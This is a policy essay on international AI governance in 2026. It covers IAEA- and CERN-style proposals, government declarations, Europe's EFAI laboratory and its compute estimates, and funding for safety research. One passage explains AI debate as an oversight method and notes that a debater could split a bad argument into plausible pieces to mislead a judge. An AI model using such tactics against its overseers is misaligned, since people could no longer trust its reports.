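*A CERN for AI is a distraction* argues that the world mainly lacks enforcement and political will, not research. A joint laboratory would improve safety if all the leading companies merged into it and stopped their separate work, but the post calls this unrealistic. A new European laboratory is realistic but would be two or three generations behind. A research centre without any powers would leave companies' incentives unchanged.

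The author would instead start with an international treaty on "red lines", meaning things that no AI system may do or no developer may build. An inspection body would follow, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets nuclear safety standards and inspects nuclear sites. States have used this order before, signing a general convention on protecting the ozone layer and then agreeing detailed controls on chemicals in the Montreal Protocol.

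The argument is persuasive about catastrophic risk, since the calculation above shows that one safe developer achieves little while others continue. Inspectors can already count chips and check the size of training runs, but they can't yet establish that a model will never cross a behavioural red line. A treaty could therefore ban large training runs now, but the ban wouldn't show developers how to build a system safe enough to permit.

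The two approaches are compatible. In a project summary for the Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI*, Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge proposes both a monitoring agency and a joint laboratory. Only countries that accepted verifiable rules on computing could import large numbers of chips, and the laboratory would take over training the most advanced models. This would give countries something in return for accepting inspections.

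In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, Brundage argues that such an agency could know where the largest data centres are and inspect them, but that the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme shows this would not be enough to prevent international crises. Governments would still have to decide how to respond to any violation that inspectors reported.

### How long an international laboratory takes

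CERN, one of the most successful examples of international science, took years to set up. In December 1949, a French official read out the physicist Louis de Broglie's proposal for a shared laboratory. UNESCO, the UN's science and culture agency, agreed to help in June 1950. Eleven countries signed a first agreement in 1952, and negotiators completed the full convention the following year. Seifert, in *All sounds good except when you look*, counts almost four and a half years from the proposal to ratification by all twelve founding states. CERN's first accelerator started in 1957, nearly eight years after the proposal.

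ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, has taken much longer. China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States signed the agreement to build it in 2006 and hoped to start the reactor about ten years later. Under the schedule announced in 2024, research will begin in 2034 and experiments with the fuel mixture intended for power stations in 2039. ITER shows that rival powers can build something together, but that the work may be slow.

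If governments proposed an AI laboratory in January 2027 and kept to CERN's pace, they would ratify the treaty in mid-2031 and start the first machine in late 2034. RAND's *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (2025) describes the emergence of AGI between 2030 and 2040 as plausible. The laboratory could therefore open after the technology it was supposed to make safe has already emerged. Even short delays matter in AI, as ARIA found with its cancelled machine-learning award.

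An AI laboratory should be faster to equip than CERN or ITER because it can buy or rent standard chips rather than build a unique machine. The comparison is more relevant to how long negotiations would take. The Centre for Future Generations proposes avoiding a new treaty by using Article 187 of an existing EU treaty, which lets the Union set up joint research bodies. This would probably save years, but it would keep the laboratory within the EU's legal framework, whereas CERN's own treaty gives it stable funding and independence. A consortium that wanted results before 2030 could start with grants to existing teams and negotiate a permanent institution later.

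### What governments agreed to in 2026

International support for controlling AI grew in 2026, but most of it was for testing and inspection. In September the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The European Commission and leaders and ministers from 21 countries had signed it by the next day, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed.

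The signatories want mandatory tests before companies release advanced models, and outside evaluators with enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution", as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). This body would set standards, help with verification and bring states together when AI reached certain levels of ability. Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Norway's prime minister compared it to the IAEA, so the plan is for an inspectorate rather than a laboratory.

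The statement is not binding. It creates no agency, sets no thresholds and requires no tests, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). It also doesn't call for slower development, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, although the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for a slowdown earlier that month.

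A week later, companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. These promises are the most specific of the year and have checkable deadlines, but they give other countries no role.

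In November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) points out that the signatories set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

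A ban like MAGIC's would need both the United States and China. Senior officials from the two countries met on 20 September and promised further talks on AI safety, according to The Straits Times. After meeting President Xi in November, President Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). The US Treasury Secretary said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026), no written statement from the talks includes this.

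UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the Finnish and Norwegian initiative in September. On 23 November he made a non-binding request for countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (November 2026).

None of these initiatives bans private development or provides money, chips or staff for a joint laboratory, though Europe launched its own laboratory in December. MAGIC therefore has almost no political support in its original form. The promises could still help a consortium repair existing models if companies gave outside evaluators enough access to those models.

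## Joint efforts that exist in 2026: a European laboratory and shared safety research

On 2 December 2026 Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission. It is the closest thing yet to a CERN for AI. *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), the official communiqué from the Élysée (the French president's office), describes a non-profit laboratory that will do open research. The laboratory is meant to do work that is too long-term for venture capital and needs more computing power than a university has.

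### What the laboratory is for

The founders want to keep talented researchers in Europe, make Europe less dependent on foreign technology and create new companies. Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026) describes the project simply as a way to foster start-ups. The laboratory will look beyond large language models to models of the physical world, new machine learning methods and AI that speeds up scientific discovery, according to a Polish news report, Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży*. These aims do not include safety or formal guarantees.

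Some of the research could still help, because ARIA's original gatekeeper needed a world model and EFAI plans to build models of the physical world. But people may not be able to check a model even if it predicts well, and a proof based on a simulator that nobody can inspect would be weak evidence about the real world. The laboratory would have to make its models auditable as well as accurate, which is a different and probably harder research goal.

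### Legal form and timetable

The founding states and the Commission are setting up a European digital infrastructure consortium (EDIC), a legal form that lets at least three EU countries run a digital project together. They would share computing power through the EDIC. A separate non-profit European company, with the EDIC as a shareholder, would run the laboratory, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). A scientific advisory committee will help choose the laboratory's leaders and its first lines of research.

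This structure avoids the years of treaty negotiation that CERN needed. EFAI seems to have grown out of a plan by France, Germany and the Commission, which was due to start in the first quarter of 2026 according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Frontier AI initiative*. Bertuzzi's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* (2026) reported that the funding, site and leadership were undecided in February. The laboratory should now open in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. Even with that delay, it would be set up far faster than CERN was, but it has no researchers at work yet.

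### How big the offer is

The founders say the initial resources exceed €1 billion. Private partners, including the chipmaker AMD and the German technology company Schwarz Digits, have pledged about €800 million over five years. Some of this will be computing power and engineering help instead of cash, according to Super Express.

The states may contribute up to 100 million hours of processor time a year for five years. This is the least certain part of the offer. The Élysée calls it a plan, while Super Express reports that the states are still studying it. At an assumed price of €2 an hour, the full five-year contribution would be worth €1 billion, more than all the private pledges combined.

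A year has 8,760 hours, so 100 million processor-hours is the same as

100,000,000 / 8,760 ≈ 11,400

processors running day and night. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power the leading American developers were using at the end of 2025. The unit is one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. The last column assumes that EFAI's processors would be about as fast as an H100.

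| Developer | Computing power, in H100s | EFAI's planned computing, as a share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 0.7% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 0.7% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 1.0% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 1.1% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 1.9% |

These figures are rough, and Epoch AI's 90% range for OpenAI runs from about 1.25 million to 2.19 million. The public computers may also have faster chips. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) rates Google's TPUv7 as equal to about 2.3 H100s, based on peak 8-bit operations. With chips that fast, EFAI would have 1.5% of OpenAI's computing power. The companies also use much of their capacity to serve customers. OpenAI divided its computing about evenly between research and customers in 2025, so comparing EFAI with OpenAI's research computing alone would roughly double EFAI's share again.

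But the companies are growing quickly. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, and it has committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026, three times as much as the year before. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. At that rate, it spends the equivalent of EFAI's five-year private pledge in under ten days.

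### What 100 million hours could train

The offer looks much better if the laboratory doesn't try to match these companies. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per weight for each token of text. If a processor manages 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, about 40% of what an H100 can do at its peak, three sizes of model would need the following:

| Model | Training text | Processor-hours for one model | Models from one year's offer |
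|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | 20 billion tokens | 83 | 1.2 million |
| 10 billion weights | 1 trillion tokens | 42,000 | 2,400 |
| 400 billion weights | 10 trillion tokens | 17 million | 6 |

The first two rows show the model sizes that matter for testing new designs. For example, researchers could test the assumptions behind LawZero's safety theorem by training ten thousand networks with a billion weights each. This would take about 830,000 hours, less than 1% of the hours offered in a year. One of LawZero's planned comparisons between Scientist AI and an ordinary model, with up to 10 billion weights each, would take up to about 84,000 hours, less than 0.1% of the hours offered in a year.

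Small runs also suit public computers in different countries. If the 11,400 processors were divided equally among five sites, thousands of independent experiments would finish about as quickly as before, since they don't need to exchange data. Training one model with 400 billion weights would take about ten months at a single site, compared with two months on all the processors together.

### EUROPA, an open model with 400 billion weights

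The European Commission is meanwhile funding a large conventional model. In February 2026 it opened a competition to train one, which it announced in *Turning strategy into action* (2026). The prize includes substantial computing power, and the organisers hoped the models would outperform the best in the world, according to Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”* (2026). The Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan for multilingual AI dominance through open-source innovation* reports that EUROPA plans an openly available model with more than 400 billion weights that works in all 24 official EU languages. The purpose is to give businesses, researchers and public institutions wider access to advanced AI and to make Europe more independent.

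Nobody will be able to verify such a model's weights with present methods, because it would be about 2,900 times the size of VGGNet16, the largest network in the 2026 verification competition. But open weights would make it a good subject for repair, since one team could publish a provable repair for a list of failures and a team in another country could check the certificate without asking a company for access. Both teams would need substantial hardware, because at two bytes per weight the model would take up about 800 gigabytes, ten times the memory of a standard H100.

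Filtering dangerous material out of the data, as O'Brien and colleagues did in *Deep Ignorance*, is a safety measure that has to come before training. It is especially valuable for an open model, which nobody can recall after release. Filtering EUROPA's data would take more work than in the original experiment because the word lists and classifiers would have to cover 24 languages. An English-only filter would leave the same knowledge available in the other 23.

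### Known methods or a bet on something new

EUROPA and EFAI are on opposite sides of a dispute over how latecomers should spend their money. The policy analyst Anton Leicht argued in June 2026 that latecomers must use methods known to work. In February, the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, had favoured betting on alternatives to those methods.

The recent record of companies trailing the leading developers supports Leicht. In October Epoch AI found that the best model with public weights, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI. A developer with much less money can evidently stay fairly close by using familiar methods, but no laboratory has come as close with a fundamentally different design.

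The same evidence can also support the opposite conclusion, because if good open models are already free to download, another one adds little unless it is better or does something the others can't. EUROPA's 24 languages partly answer this objection. EFAI, with around 1% of a leading developer's computing power, would have a weak case for training a general chatbot.

Anyone who wants formal guarantees has a further reason to bet on alternatives, because known methods produce capable models whose weights researchers can prove very little about. Spending more on the same methods would produce a better model with the same problem. A laboratory could start small by training ten new designs with 10 billion weights each, using about 0.4% of EFAI's annual computing, and continue only with those that perform comparably to an ordinary model of the same size. This test would sometimes give the wrong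 answer, since some ideas that work at that size will fail at a larger one, and a few might need more computing before they show any advantage. It would still use far less computing than testing the designs at 400 billion weights.

Known methods are, on balance, the better choice for repair, because people are using conventional models now and a technique that works on one is likely to be useful on others.

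### The Alignment Project

Countries can also collaborate on research without a joint laboratory. The UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million for research on keeping AI systems under control and acting as intended. Its partners include Canada's AI safety institute, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. OpenAI and Microsoft joined later. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, and the British government had announced the first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries.

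That is about a thirtieth of EFAI's initial resources, but safety is the fund's whole purpose. Its research agenda includes branches of mathematics that could lead to guarantees, such as complexity theory, learning theory, game theory and cryptography.

Debate is an example of the kind of guarantee that complexity theory can offer. Suppose an AI system reports the result of a calculation with a million steps, far too many for a person to check. A second system, which can do the same calculation, disputes the result. The procedure is as follows:

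1. The first system states what the value was after step 500,000.
2. The second system says whether that value is right. If it is wrong, there must be a mistake in the first half. If it is right, the mistake must be in the second half.
3. They repeat this with the half in dispute. After 20 rounds only one step is left, because 2<sup>20</sup> is slightly more than a million.
4. A person checks that step.

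A competent opponent can always point the person to a mistake in a false result, and an honest first system can defend every step of a true one. The person does not need to trust either system and never looks at any weights, so the method could work with existing models as well as successors.

The guarantee holds only if the question breaks down into steps a person can judge and the opponent can find the mistake. Either assumption can fail. A debater may split a bad argument into so many plausible pieces that an honest opponent knows the conclusion is false but can't find the error. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proved in 2025 that a modified form of debate avoids this problem under additional assumptions, one of which is that small errors in estimating the pieces do not change the conclusion much. It is still an open question whether real arguments about medicine or policy have this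 property, though experiments can help answer it.

Governments and competing companies have been willing to pay for the same safety research through the fund, but there is no evidence yet that the research leads to guarantees for models people use. The first grants were less than a year old in December 2026, a short time for mathematical research.

### The Singapore Consensus

Sharing an agenda takes even fewer resources. More than 100 researchers from 11 countries, including the United States and China, contributed to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which followed a conference in April 2025. They divided safety research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems and controlling systems after release. They also looked for research that rivals could share without giving up a commercial or military advantage, as competing aircraft makers do with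 safety information.

According to the document, the verification methods of 2025 could not give strong assurance about the behaviour of the most advanced systems. That judgement still holds for the weights of large models, but it is now less accurate for the software around them, since AI agents have written proofs for the core of Signal's encryption. Anyone writing an agenda today would have reason to give verified software much higher priority.

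The Consensus has no budget, staff or computers, and it is not binding. Its value is that American and Chinese researchers signed the same list of problems, whereas neither country's government signed the Finnish and Norwegian statement or the Paris Call.

### Which arrangement suits which task

Repair mostly needs many small teams. Provable repair of a model with 3 billion weights ran on a single GPU, and universities can write tests, collect failures and check certificates without moving to a common site. A fund like the Alignment Project can pay for this quickly, but its grants end, and someone would have to keep checking repairs and maintaining the collection of failures for as long as people use the models. That is a job for a permanent office with a modest staff. For closed models, the office would also need the companies to agree to give it access. Companies that already pay into a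 shared fund may be easier to persuade, though their money also gives them some influence over what research the fund supports.

New designs start in much the same way, with mathematics and small experiments that grants can cover. They need a joint laboratory later, when a promising design has to be scaled up and should have its chips in one place and the same engineers for years. EFAI could take a design from a billion weights to perhaps a hundred billion. Its initial resources are more than five times the maximum that Canada and Germany have promised LawZero, but it could not pay for a full-sized Scientist AI, which Bengio expects to cost billions.

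EFAI could take on this role without a new institution or much money. Reserving 5% of its planned computing time for designs with provable properties would provide 5 million hours a year, enough to train about 120 models with 10 billion weights each. The advisory committee has not yet chosen the first lines of research, so the founding states could ask for this share before the laboratory opens in 2027.
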